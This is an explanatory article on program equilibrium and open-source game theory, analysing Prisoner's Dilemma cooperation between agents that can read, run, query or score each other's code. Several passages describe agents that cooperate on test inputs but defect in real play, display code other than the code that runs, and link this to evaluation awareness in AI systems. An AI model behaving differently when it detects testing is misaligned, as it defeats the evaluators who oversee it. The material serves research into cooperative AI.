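# Pareto-inefficient outcomes between agents that can read each other's decision algorithms

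## Why agents that can read each other's code may still defect

An outcome is Pareto-inefficient when another available outcome would make at least one player better off and none worse off. Two agents can end up in such an outcome even when each has the other's complete source code. In game theory, players usually cannot see how their opponents decide, but a program can take another program's source code as input and work out from it what the other will do. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer write in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this setting can model AI agents, mutually transparent institutions and commitments.

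*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on clean streets in its own town at 3 units and doesn't care about the other town's streets. Each fund gets 40,000 units of benefit if both give to the climate, but only 30,000 if both clean their own streets. Yet whatever the other fund does, a fund gains 10,000 units by moving its money from the climate to its own streets. Running both funds on open-source software, so that each can inspect how the other will allocate its money, does not obviously help.

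### The game

The funds face a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first tried out on two colleagues in 1950. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. The payoffs used from here on are these, with the row player's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

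Put differently, a player who cooperates gives up 1 in order to hand the other player 3.

One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Defection strictly dominates cooperation here because it yields 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. If both players cooperate, either could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting, and if only one defects, the other could raise its payoff from −1 to 0 by defecting too.

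Mutual defection is also the only Pareto-inefficient cell of the table, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to it. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-efficient and remains so if the players can randomise, but in some Prisoner's Dilemmas randomising makes it inefficient. If the lone defector earned 6 instead of 3, two players could each expect about 2.08 by cooperating with probability 5/6, slightly more than they get by cooperating for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the condition that excludes this in a symmetric game: mutual cooperation must give each player at least the average of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. In the table above, that average is 1.

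A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it responds as well as it can. Column hurts Row most by defecting, and Row's best response then yields 0. The same holds with the roles reversed, so each player's minimax payoff is 0, which is also what each gets from mutual defection.

### Reading the code and replying to it

Suppose that two agents, A and B, each receive the other's exact source code before they act. This is full transparency, in the strongest sense of the word. Suppose also that each uses the code in the most natural way, by finding out what the other will do and then choosing the best reply. If A finds that B will cooperate, A defects, because defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If A finds that B will defect, A also defects, because defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. B makes the same comparison about A, so both defect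 and get 0.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament in which every program receives its opponent's source code. A program could simulate its opponent and then play the best reply, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another and neither program ever finishes. Howard remarks that the simulation is unnecessary, because defection is the best reply to anything the opponent might do. A program that reads its opponent and replies optimally therefore behaves exactly like DefectBot, the standard name for a program that ignores its input and defects.

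So the source code made A certain of B's action, but uncertainty had never been the obstacle to A's cooperating. It can be in other games. If the lone defector in the table earned 1 instead of 3, the best reply to cooperation would be to cooperate, and an agent that could see the other cooperating would do the same. (Game theorists call a game with this structure a stag hunt.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the obstacle is the temptation to defect, which is just as strong when an agent can see that the other will cooperate.

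David Hume gave an early example of this problem. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each would gain from the other's help. The farmer whose corn ripens later would have to help first, but he expects no help in return, because the other will already have his harvest in. So he doesn't help, and both lose their harvests. In the payoffs used here, a second mover who sees cooperation defects to get 3 instead of 2. A first mover who cooperated would therefore get −1, so it defects. The second mover would do better if it could bind itself in advance to imitate the first mover, and if the first mover could see that it was bound. Both would then get 2. Announcing the intention achieves little, since the first mover can work out that the second will gain by dropping it. Code is a more promising way to commit, as long as the code that the other agent reads is the code that will run.

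### Like reasoners, and where influence comes from

An older argument for cooperating in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, which Anatol Rapoport put forward in 1966, doesn't involve code. In Howard's retelling, Row reasons that Column is equally rational and in the same situation, so Column will reach the same conclusion, just as two good students given the same sum get the same answer. This rules out the outcomes where only one player defects. Row is left with a choice between 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection, and so should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" in 1983 and thought it required only knowing that the other player had similar cognitive aptitudes.

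Cooperating can be the better choice even if the players are not perfect duplicates. Let *r* be the probability that the other player does the same as I do. My expected payoff is 2*r* − (1 − *r*) = 3*r* − 1 if I cooperate and 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 3*r* if I defect, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever *r* exceeds 2/3.

The objection is that similarity gives neither player any influence over the other. Column's choice may well match Row's, but Row's cooperation does not cause Column to cooperate. If Row cannot affect the probability *q* that Column cooperates, *q* should be held fixed when comparing Row's options. Row then expects 3*q* − 1 from cooperating and 3*q* from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 for every value of *q*. The two calculations follow evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about the other player's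 choice, while causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. The dispute between them dates from Robert Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has either filled a box or left it empty, depending on what it expects the chooser to do. Both sides still have committed adherents.

However that dispute is resolved, when one player's program reads the other's and acts on what it finds, the program being read causally influences the reader's move. Mere resemblance between players gives their choices a common origin but no such influence on each other. Howard describes a program on a fast computer that has time to calculate how a program on a slow computer will play, and then makes the same move. The slow program therefore earns 2 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, and it cannot earn 3. Even a strict causal decision theorist would write a slow program that cooperates,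 because its text is among the causes of what the fast program does.

Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that an algorithm outputs its decision to cooperate after the causal pathway through which it benefits from that decision. The benefit comes from the opponent reading its code, which happens before the algorithm acts. A competent reader can still detect a program that will defect at the last moment, because the instruction to do so is somewhere in its code.

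This also explains more exactly why A and B did so badly. Each read the other's code, but neither responded to cooperation with cooperation. B would have defected against any code A could have had, so A's code had no influence on B, even though B had read all of it. Reading makes it possible for one agent's code to influence another's action, but the reader must also be built to cooperate in response to cooperation.

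### The program game

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) treats the question of how agents ought to be built as a choice made by the people who build them. In an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, called the base game, players choose actions. In the corresponding program game, each player *i* instead submits a program *p*ᵢ in an agreed language. Each program receives the source code of the others and outputs an action, or a probability for each action, and the players receive the payoffs of the base game. If *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, *p*₂) is player *i*'s expected payoff from a pair of programs, the pair is a program equilibrium when player 1 has no other program *p*₁′ with *U*₁(*p*₁′, *p*₂) > *U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂), and the same holds for player 2. Every program must halt, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a language without loops.

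A program equilibrium is thus a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs. As Critch emphasises, the resulting actions need not form a Nash equilibrium of the base game. The dominance argument does not directly apply to program equilibria, because dominance compares two actions while holding the other player's action fixed, and changing one's program may change the other player's action. Against the fast copying program, DefectBot earns 0 and CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, earns 2, so DefectBot is not a dominant choice in the program game.

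Two programs can cooperate when they meet even though one designer would have done better to submit a different program. CooperateBot and the copying program cooperate, but they are not a program equilibrium, because the copying program's designer could submit DefectBot instead and collect 3. If CooperateBot is replaced with a program that cooperates when its opponent's code exactly matches the copying program's and defects otherwise, the two programs still cooperate, and they are now a program equilibrium. The copying program's designer cannot gain by switching, since the new program defects against any other program, which then earns at most 0. The other designer already gets 2, and the only alternative against the copying program is still 0. Nigel Howard (a different Howard) found a solution of the same form in his work on "metagames" of conditional strategies, in which one player imitates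 and the other cooperates only with an imitator.

Two copies of DefectBot also form a program equilibrium, because no program that either designer could submit would earn more than 0 against DefectBot. The program game makes cooperation possible among designers who care only about their own payoffs, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, want to study how given programs behave whether or not their designers are in equilibrium, and they call this broader study open-source game theory. They want this because the outcome of a single game between two fully specified programs can be hard to foresee, and it makes little sense to model designers as being in equilibrium when they cannot tell what their own programs will do. Conitzer and Oesterheld have a different reservation, which is that the program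 game places all the rationality in the designers and does not address how an agent should itself reason or learn when it can read another agent's code. They accept that this may be appropriate, since people are currently the designers, but they would like a theory for the agent too.

R. P. McAfee had the basic result in an unpublished 1984 paper on computability in economic decisions. Howard reached it independently in 1988 and heard of McAfee's version only as his own article was about to go to print. He had worked from a suggestion by the economist K. G. Binmore about players who wear their own source code, encoded as a number, on their foreheads, though Binmore himself rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. In 2004 Tennenholtz introduced the name "program equilibrium" and extended the analysis from the Prisoner's Dilemma to games in general. *Program equilibrium*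 (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. All these early constructions relied on a program recognising an exact copy of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with mathematical proofs about what the other program will do. In 2022 Critch and colleagues used proofs of limited length to show how counterintuitive the results can be.

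### Exploitation and inefficiency

A lone defection, with payoffs of (3, −1), is a failure because one player exploits the other. Unlike mutual defection, it is Pareto-efficient. Every other outcome in the table gives the defector less than 3, so any change that helps the victim hurts the defector. The payoffs add up to only 2, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation, but Pareto efficiency doesn't depend on the total.

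Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. DefectBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates, yet two DefectBots produce the one inefficient outcome in the table. Two CooperateBots produce an efficient outcome, but either would lose 1 against a DefectBot.

Anyone can guarantee a payoff of at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so no program equilibrium can give a player an expected payoff below 0. This rules out any equilibrium in which one player is certain to defect while the other cooperates, because the cooperator would get −1. Mutual defection can still be an equilibrium. DefectBot needs only one line of code to prevent exploitation, but if both designers submit it, each forgoes a payoff of 2. It is harder to write a program that can't be exploited and still earns 2 when it meets another program that would cooperate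 in return. CliqueBot does this, but it cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own, which is the narrowest possible set of partners.

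## What it can mean for an agent to be transparent

CliqueBot can check its opponent's source code for an exact match without understanding any of it, while Howard's fast program needs only the move that the slow program's code produces. Both opponents are fully transparent, but CliqueBot and the fast program base their moves on different facts about them. Most agents will have less information than either program. They may be able to question another agent, or may know only that it resembles them. Whether this is enough for cooperation depends on what information an agent can base its own move on.

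### What a reader can condition on

An agent that has only the text of the other's program can base its move on any feature of that text it can compute. The most useful feature is whether the text exactly matches its own, because two identical deterministic programs that receive the same input must make the same move. Other surface features reveal little about how the program will play, since changing one character can turn cooperation into defection, and programs with hardly a line in common can play alike. The text also omits any private facts that the program receives only when it runs.

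An agent that understands the other's text can base its choice on how the other will respond to it. Understanding can be difficult even with the complete text. If the agents are neural networks, the text is a long list of numerical weights, and at least one of the two must read a network at least as large as itself. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, point out that most successes of machine learning use networks orders of magnitude larger than their inputs. They knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks to play under full transparency.

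An agent with a copy of another program can run it without understanding it. The agent can feed the copy any input and base its own action on the output, but it learns only about the inputs it tries. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a small library of programs that includes TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. Two TitForTatBots cooperate with each other. The library also contains OBot, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot. But TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot, so OBot defects against TitForTatBot and gets 3, while TitForTatBot gets −1. TitForTatBot correctly predicted how OBot would treat CooperateBot, but did not test how OBot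 would treat TitForTatBot itself.

An agent may also be able to query the other as a black box, sending it inputs without holding a copy, and base its own choice on the answers. It has less control than an agent that runs a copy, because it relies on the other side to pass its queries to the program that will actually play, and that program may be able to distinguish a query from the real game.

A similarity score reduces the comparison to one number. The agent can cooperate when the number is high and defect when it is low, but it can't tell how the two agents differ.

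Knowing that the code on display is the code that will run is separate from all of these. A reader with this assurance learns nothing more about the text itself, but knows that the other agent will act according to it. Without the assurance, an agent can base its action only on what the other chose to show it, much like Hume's first farmer, who hears a promise of help that his neighbour will later have reason to break.

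### Players who may be noticed

An agent can be partly transparent without showing any code. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) describe two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued brings a larger penalty *p*, so the firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm discusses its decision privately with its board, but the decision may leak. Suppose a firm believes that a decision to sue will leak with probability ε, and that the other firm will sue in return if it finds out. Suing then gains *r* but adds an expected penalty of *pε*, so the firm does better not to sue when *pε* exceeds *r*.

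Game theory usually treats players as opaque, meaning that one player's change of plan does not affect what the others do. A player comparing two actions therefore uses the same beliefs about the others for both. Halpern and Pass call players translucent if they may believe that others would respond to a change of plan. Such a player has one set of beliefs about what will happen if he keeps to his intended action, and another for each action he might switch to. He is rational if his expected payoff from the intended action is at least as high as from any alternative, when each payoff is calculated using the beliefs for that action.

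Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, put numbers on these beliefs. Their Prisoner's Dilemma lets each player pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. In the game used here, *c* is 1 and *b* is 3. A player intends to cooperate and believes that:

- the partner, if it notices nothing, will cooperate with probability β;
- the partner will notice a switch to defection with probability α;
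- a partner that notices will defect.

If the player cooperates, he expects β*b* − *c*. If he switches, he saves the cost but receives the benefit only when the partner would have cooperated and fails to notice the switch, so he expects (1 − α)β*b*. Cooperating is better when αβ*b* > *c*.

Suppose the partner is certain to cooperate unless it detects a switch (β = 1). Cooperating yields 2 and switching yields 3(1 − α). The two are equal when α is 1/3, and cooperating is strictly better when α is higher. If the partner would cooperate only half the time, the required probability of detection rises to 2/3. If β is below 1/3, even certain detection is not enough, because the partner was unlikely to cooperate anyway and the player loses too little by being detected.

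This reasoning is compatible with the dominance argument for defection, which holds the partner's action fixed. Halpern and Pass replace ordinary dominance with a much stricter test. An action is "minimax dominated" if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative. Cooperation can yield 2 and defection can yield 0, so cooperation is not minimax dominated. Defection isn't either. Their main theorem shows that the actions that survive repeated elimination of minimax dominated actions are exactly those that rational players can choose when each believes that the others would remain rational even if he switched, that they believe the same, and so on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that allows both actions. This generality makes the prediction weak, since translucency can justify cooperation only when combined with beliefs about detection that the theory does not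 supply.

Those beliefs may also be false. Capraro and Halpern wanted to explain why people cooperate in laboratory experiments with anonymous partners whose faces they cannot see. They suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where these are "arguably inappropriate". Their results depend only on what the player believes, not on what the partner would actually do. Their account fits an experiment in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they did not know it. If the other player has already chosen, a visible change of plan cannot affect that choice. However, Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that a rival model, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever ends up worst off, predicts the same regularities across the social dilemmas they studied.

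An agent's false belief that its partner can detect defection is a poor basis for cooperation, because a designer who realises the belief is false can replace the agent with one that defects and raise the payoff from 2 to 3. The program game avoids this problem by assuming that every player knows the others' programs, an assumption that Halpern and Pass deliberately drop.

### From the opponent's program to a belief

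Duclaux and colleagues keep the program game but vary how much each program learns about its opponent. Both designers choose from the same finite set of programs, Σ. Each program receives a belief, meaning a probability for each program in Σ, instead of its opponent's source code, and chooses its action based on that belief. A transparency map τ₁ fixes which belief player 1's program receives for each program player 2 could submit, and τ₂ does the same for player 2's program. If the designers submit *p*₁ and *p*₂, player 1's program acts on τ₁(*p*₂) and player 2's program acts on τ₂(*p*₁).

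Full transparency means that the belief always puts probability 1 on the program the opponent submitted. At the other extreme, the map is constant, so a program receives the same belief whatever opponent it faces. It then learns nothing about the opponent, and its designer is in effect choosing an action. Everything in between is partial transparency. The map is part of the environment, not something the program works out, and a bad map can produce beliefs that put high probability on the wrong program.

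A small example shows that cooperation does not require certainty about the opponent's program. Let Σ contain CooperateBot, DefectBot and a third program, Cautious, which cooperates if its belief assigns at least 80% to the opponent being Cautious. Suppose the map assigns 90% to the opponent's actual program and 5% to each of the others. Two copies of Cautious then cooperate and get 2 each. If one designer switches to DefectBot, the other's program assigns only 5% to Cautious and defects, so the designer who switched gets 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. If the map instead assigns only 70% to the actual program, Cautious always defects, even against its own copy, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

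Duclaux and colleagues use a more general rule of this kind. Each program adds up the probabilities that the belief assigns to opponents with which the program would cooperate. It cooperates if the total reaches a fixed threshold, which the authors call the program's caution.

They build their maps using one of two measures of distance between programs, and with either measure the belief concentrates on programs close to the real one. The behavioural distance between two programs is the number of opponents in the library against which they act differently. The syntactic distance is based on the number of changes needed to turn the structure of one program's source code into the other's. The two distances can differ, since programs with different source code may act identically against every opponent in the library. With either measure, full cooperation in their main experiments became possible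 only above a critical level of transparency.

### Deviations that the other side cannot see

Under some transparency maps a program learns a great deal about its opponent and the outcome still doesn't change. Duclaux and colleagues give a condition under which this happens. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program *p* that it might submit, every belief that its program might receive, and every action *x*, there is a substitute program with two properties:

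- the opponent's program receives the same belief about the substitute as about *p*;
- the substitute plays *x* when it receives the belief in question.

A player has undetectable deviations if it can make its program do anything in the actual encounter without changing what the other side sees. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which neither designer randomises over programs, are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game.

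To prove this, suppose that *p*₁ and *p*₂ are in equilibrium and play actions *a*₁ and *a*₂. Let *x* be a best reply for player 1 to *a*₂ in the base game. Since player 1 has undetectable deviations, there is a program *q*₁ that plays *x* on the belief τ₁(*p*₂) and for which τ₂(*q*₁) = τ₂(*p*₁). If player 1 submits *q*₁ instead, player 2's program gets the same input and still plays *a*₂, so player 1 gets the payoff of *x* against *a*₂. Because *p*₁ was an equilibrium choice, *a*₁ must do at least as well against *a*₂ as *x* does, so *a*₁ is also a best reply to *a*₂. The same argument applies to player 2, so (*a*₁, *a*₂) is a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

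For the converse, suppose each designer submits a program that ignores its input and plays that designer's action in a given pure Nash equilibrium. A designer who switches programs changes only its own action, and no other action would do better because the original actions form a Nash equilibrium. This half of the proof works for every transparency map, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma however much the programs learn about each other.

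The theorem does not cover designers who randomise over programs. A designer facing several possible opponents may need a single substitute that defects against all of them, but the definition guarantees only a suitable substitute for each belief separately.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in any pure equilibrium if even one of them can deviate undetected. The first half of the proof shows that this player must defect. The other player would get −1 by cooperating, so it defects too. A fully transparent agent therefore gains nothing from its transparency if its partner can deviate undetected.

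Black-box testing has the same problem. Suppose that B can send A's program a thousand test inputs and see the answers, but none of those inputs is the one the program will receive in the actual game. A's designer can write a program that cooperates on all thousand and defects on everything else. B sees a perfect record, and its program's response to that record cannot depend on what A will do in the actual game. More tests of the same sort do not help. Duclaux and colleagues observe that testing can deter such behaviour only if the program cannot distinguish test inputs from those it meets in the real interaction. They connect this with evaluation awareness in AI systems, the possibility that a system recognises when someone is testing it.

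The theorem also shows what happens when nothing ties the displayed code to the running code. Each submission is then a text for display paired with a program that runs. Because the opponent's belief depends only on the display, a designer can leave the display unchanged and substitute a program that always plays *x*, for any *x*, which is an undetectable deviation. Two designers could both display CliqueBot and both run DefectBot. Even an imperfect check would make a difference. If an inspection catches a swap with probability *q*, in time for the partner to defect in response, a designer who makes the swap has an expected payoff of 3(1 − *q*) instead of 2, so swapping is worse than not swapping once *q* exceeds 1/3. The calculation is the same as for translucent players, except that the detection is now real.

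### Cooperating with those who are similar

A similarity score reveals much less than source code does, but it can still make a deviation visible. Oesterheld and colleagues set up a game in which two designers each submit a policy. Each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are, possibly with some random error, and uses only that number to determine its action. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine that a mediator might supply the number, or that the agents might see that the same code base produced them.

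In the simplest case, each designer chooses only a threshold. The policy cooperates if the perceived difference is at or below the threshold and defects otherwise. The perceived difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus an error drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each player. One version of their Prisoner's Dilemma is the game used here with 1 added to every payoff, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

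If both designers set a threshold of 1, the distance is 0, the perceived difference never exceeds 1, and both policies always cooperate. Suppose one designer lowers its threshold by a small amount *d* to defect more often. The two thresholds are then *d* apart. The deviating policy cooperates only if the error is at most 1 − 2*d*, so it defects with probability 2*d*. The other policy defects with probability *d*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the deviator saves 2*d* in costs but loses 3*d* in benefits, so its expected payoff falls from 2 to 2 − *d*. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because it creates the same distance and saves no costs.

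By the same calculation, the signal would be too weak if cooperating gave the partner less than twice what the cooperator lost, because a policy would then gain by lowering its threshold. For this kind of random error, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the partner gains at least twice what the cooperator loses, two thresholds form an equilibrium if and only if either both are at or below 0, so that both policies always defect, or they are equal and lie above 0 but no higher than the maximum error. Two thresholds of 1/2 are therefore also an equilibrium. Each policy then cooperates half the time and has an expected payoff of 1, which is worse for both than two thresholds of 1.

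If the score is the same whatever the designers submit, the game has only its original equilibria. With the right score, any outcome that gives both players at least their minimax payoff can arise in equilibrium, as under full transparency. The score only needs two values: 0 if both designers have submitted the intended policies, and 1 otherwise. Each intended policy responds to a 1 by playing whatever holds the other player to its minimax payoff. This is close to CliqueBot, except that the comparison is part of the signal instead of the programs.

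Such scores can support lopsided outcomes. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only two times in three, giving expected payoffs of 1 and about 2.33. Oesterheld and colleagues show that more natural scores remove this asymmetry. They assume a symmetric game in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two players' actions, as it is here. They also assume that the score treats the players alike, that it is lowest between copies, and that players learn nothing about the other policy from a high score. Any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on then gives both players the same payoff. The idea behind the proof is that a player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

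Learning agents may not find such an equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating and defecting are themselves complex functions that a network has to learn. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection −5. The two networks took turns adjusting their weights towards a best response to the other's current policy. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.257. Cooperation is hard to start because, although cooperating with similar policies is a best response to a policy that does the same, defection is a best response to almost anything else, including a randomly initialised network.

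Each network was then first trained to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. After this preparation, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the two players' payoffs typically differed by only about 0.04. The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparation, but cooperated less once they began adapting to each other. Random networks are also easy to tell from copies, so the preparation did not include the most dangerous kind of opponent, one that training has made uncooperative. The experiments therefore show that learning can reach these equilibria and stay near them, but only from a favourable start.

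In these games the score responds to the designers' choices. A designer who makes its policy less cooperative also makes it less similar to the other designer's policy, which then reacts. None of this requires evidential decision theory. The case is different if someone fixes the score before the agents decide what to do, because defecting can no longer change it.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, study that situation with language models. In their theory, a similarity value *s* is the probability an agent assigns to the other deviating in the same way if it deviates itself. In the game used here, an agent that leaves mutual cooperation then expects a payoff of 3(1 − *s*), so cooperation holds when *s* is at least 1/3. Translucent players have the same threshold for a different reason. A translucent player expects the partner to react to a switch,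 whereas an agent with a fixed similarity score treats its own switch as evidence about the partner's. Kundu and colleagues note that a causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation would defect at any score.

Many language models respond to such scores, but not always for good reasons. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which carry no information about how anyone will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to them much as they did to scores from relevant tests. GPT 5.4 mini defected whatever the score. Anyone who can fake a high score could exploit a model that cooperates in response, and Kundu and colleagues warn against using signals that agents cannot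 verify.

### Which kinds of transparency can change the outcome

Cooperation is an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if a switch to defection changes what the partner observes and the partner responds by defecting. The table applies this condition to designers who want only to maximise their own payoffs.

| What each agent has | Can mutual cooperation be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| The other's text, with assurance that it will run | Yes, even if the agent only checks for an exact match |
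| An understanding of that text | Yes, if the agent answers cooperation with cooperation |
| A copy of the program to run | Yes, but not if it tries only inputs that differ from the real one |
| Answers to black-box queries | Only if the other program cannot tell queries from real play |
| A similarity score that responds to changes in policy | Yes, if it falls steeply enough when one side defects more |
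| A similarity score fixed in advance | No, unless the agents take their own choices as evidence about each other's |
| A chance of noticing a switch in time to respond | Yes, from a probability of 1/3 if the partner otherwise cooperates |
| Text that may not be what runs | No, unless something makes a swap detectable |

These conditions do not give a simple ranking of the kinds of transparency. A single accurate bit that reveals whether both designers submitted the intended policies can support full cooperation, even though a thousand test answers may support none. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether a more informative map always preserves the outcomes that a less informative one could sustain. More information can expose previously unnoticed deviations, but it also changes the programs' inputs, and programs that cooperated on the old inputs may not cooperate on the new ones.

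## Cooperation with exact copies, and the equilibria it leaves open

CliqueBot needs only a few lines of code:

```
CliqueBot(opponent_text):
    if opponent_text == my_text:
        return COOPERATE
    else:
        return DEFECT
```

The test compares two strings of characters, so it always finishes. `my_text` cannot be a literal copy of the program's text written inside the program, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by giving his language a keyword, MYPROGRAM, that stands for the text of the program that contains it.

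Programmers can avoid the keyword with a technique called quining. The program stores a template of its own code, with a gap where the template itself belongs. When it runs, it inserts a quoted copy of the template into the gap, which produces the program's complete text. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues cite Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 as the general result behind this kind of self-reference. Howard wrote his 1988 program in BASIC. According to van der Hoek and colleagues, it printed "Same Program" when given its own text and "Different Program" when given any other.

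Suppose both designers submit CliqueBot. The texts match, both programs cooperate, and each designer gets 2. If one designer submits any other text, the other's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects. The designer who switched then gets 0 if the new program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Neither designer can gain by switching, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium.

### The folk theorems

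CliqueBot follows an agreed way of playing and punishes any opponent that departs from it. Players of repeated games can do the same by punishing defections in later rounds. The "folk theorems" show that such punishment can sustain any achievable payoffs above the players' minimax payoffs in an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game. A program that reads its opponent can punish a deviation in the same round, so this approach also works in a game played only once.

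Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for program games. A combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can achieve it by randomising independently and it gives each player at least its minimax payoff. His proof constructs a single program for all the players to submit. For two players, the construction goes as follows:

1. Choose a target, which specifies how likely each player is to take each action.
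2. For each player, find the punishment: the action, or mixture of actions, with which the other player can hold it to its minimax payoff.
3. Write the target and both punishments into the text of the program.
4. When the program runs, have it look up which player it is acting for.
5. Have it compare the opponent's text with its own. If they differ, it plays the punishment and stops.
6. If they match, it plays its own player's part of the target.

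Both designers submit the same text, but the program can act differently for each player. Suppose the target is for player 1 to always cooperate and player 2 to cooperate half the time. Player 1 then expects 0.5 and player 2 expects 2.5. Player 1's designer still can't gain by submitting a different text, because player 2's program would then defect and player 1 would get at most 0. CliqueBot is the special case in which the target is mutual cooperation and the punishment is defection.

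In some games, having to randomise independently limits the payoffs players can reach. Suppose two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, they get 0 each. A shared coin toss to decide who fights would give each an expected payoff of 5. Without a shared coin, the players will sometimes both fight or both relinquish. The highest equal payoff they can expect is then 3.125, which they reach by each fighting with probability 5/8.

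*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) removes this restriction. It shows that every finite two-player game has a single set of "commitment devices" that supports, in equilibrium, every payoff pair that correlated play can produce and that gives each player at least its minimax payoff. Each device consists of a proposed lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players propose the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part and use the remainder to draw the outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, so the draw is 0.3. In a fair lottery where draws below 0.5 make player 1 the fighter, player 1 then fights and player 2 relinquishes. The draw is uniform as long as one player picks its number uniformly at random, so the other cannot bias it. If the players propose different lotteries, each plays its fallback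 action, which in equilibrium serves as the punishment.

Tennenholtz's programs can output probabilities, but each designer picks one program for certain. In Kalai and colleagues' paper, the devices are deterministic and the players choose among them at random. Putting the randomness in the choice of device causes a difficulty when a punishment has to be unpredictable. One variant of the fighting game has two styles of fighting, and one player does better when the styles match while the other does better when they differ. A player must choose a style at random to hold the other to its minimax payoff. If the opponent's device could read the chosen style, it could pick the best reply. Kalai and colleagues therefore exclude devices that react to the other player's fallback action, so their theorem relies on less than full transparency.

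In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from the two actions, so independent randomising can achieve every average of the four outcomes' payoffs without a shared lottery. The punishment is to defect, which requires no randomising. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* replaces Tennenholtz's ban on loops with a penalty for computation time and derives an even more general folk theorem for ordinary programs.

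### Inefficient equilibria under full transparency

The folk theorems allow equilibria with bad outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose the punishing program's target has player 1 cooperate with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*. Player 1's expected payoff is then 3*q* − *p*, and player 2's is 3*p* − *q*. The target is an equilibrium whenever neither payoff is negative, that is, when neither player cooperates more than three times as often as the other.

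Most of these equilibria are inefficient. If *p* and *q* are both below 1, the players could each raise their probability of cooperating by a small amount *d*, and each gain 2*d*. So an efficient outcome requires at least one player to cooperate for certain. The equilibria fill two thirds of the square of possible pairs (*p*, *q*), while the efficient ones occupy only part of its edge.

Two designers might submit the same program, which cooperates with its own copy one time in ten and defects against everything else. Each designer's expected payoff is then 0.2. If one designer submitted CliqueBot instead, which always cooperates with its own copy, the other program would defect because CliqueBot's text differs from its own, and the payoff of the designer who switched would fall from 0.2 to 0.

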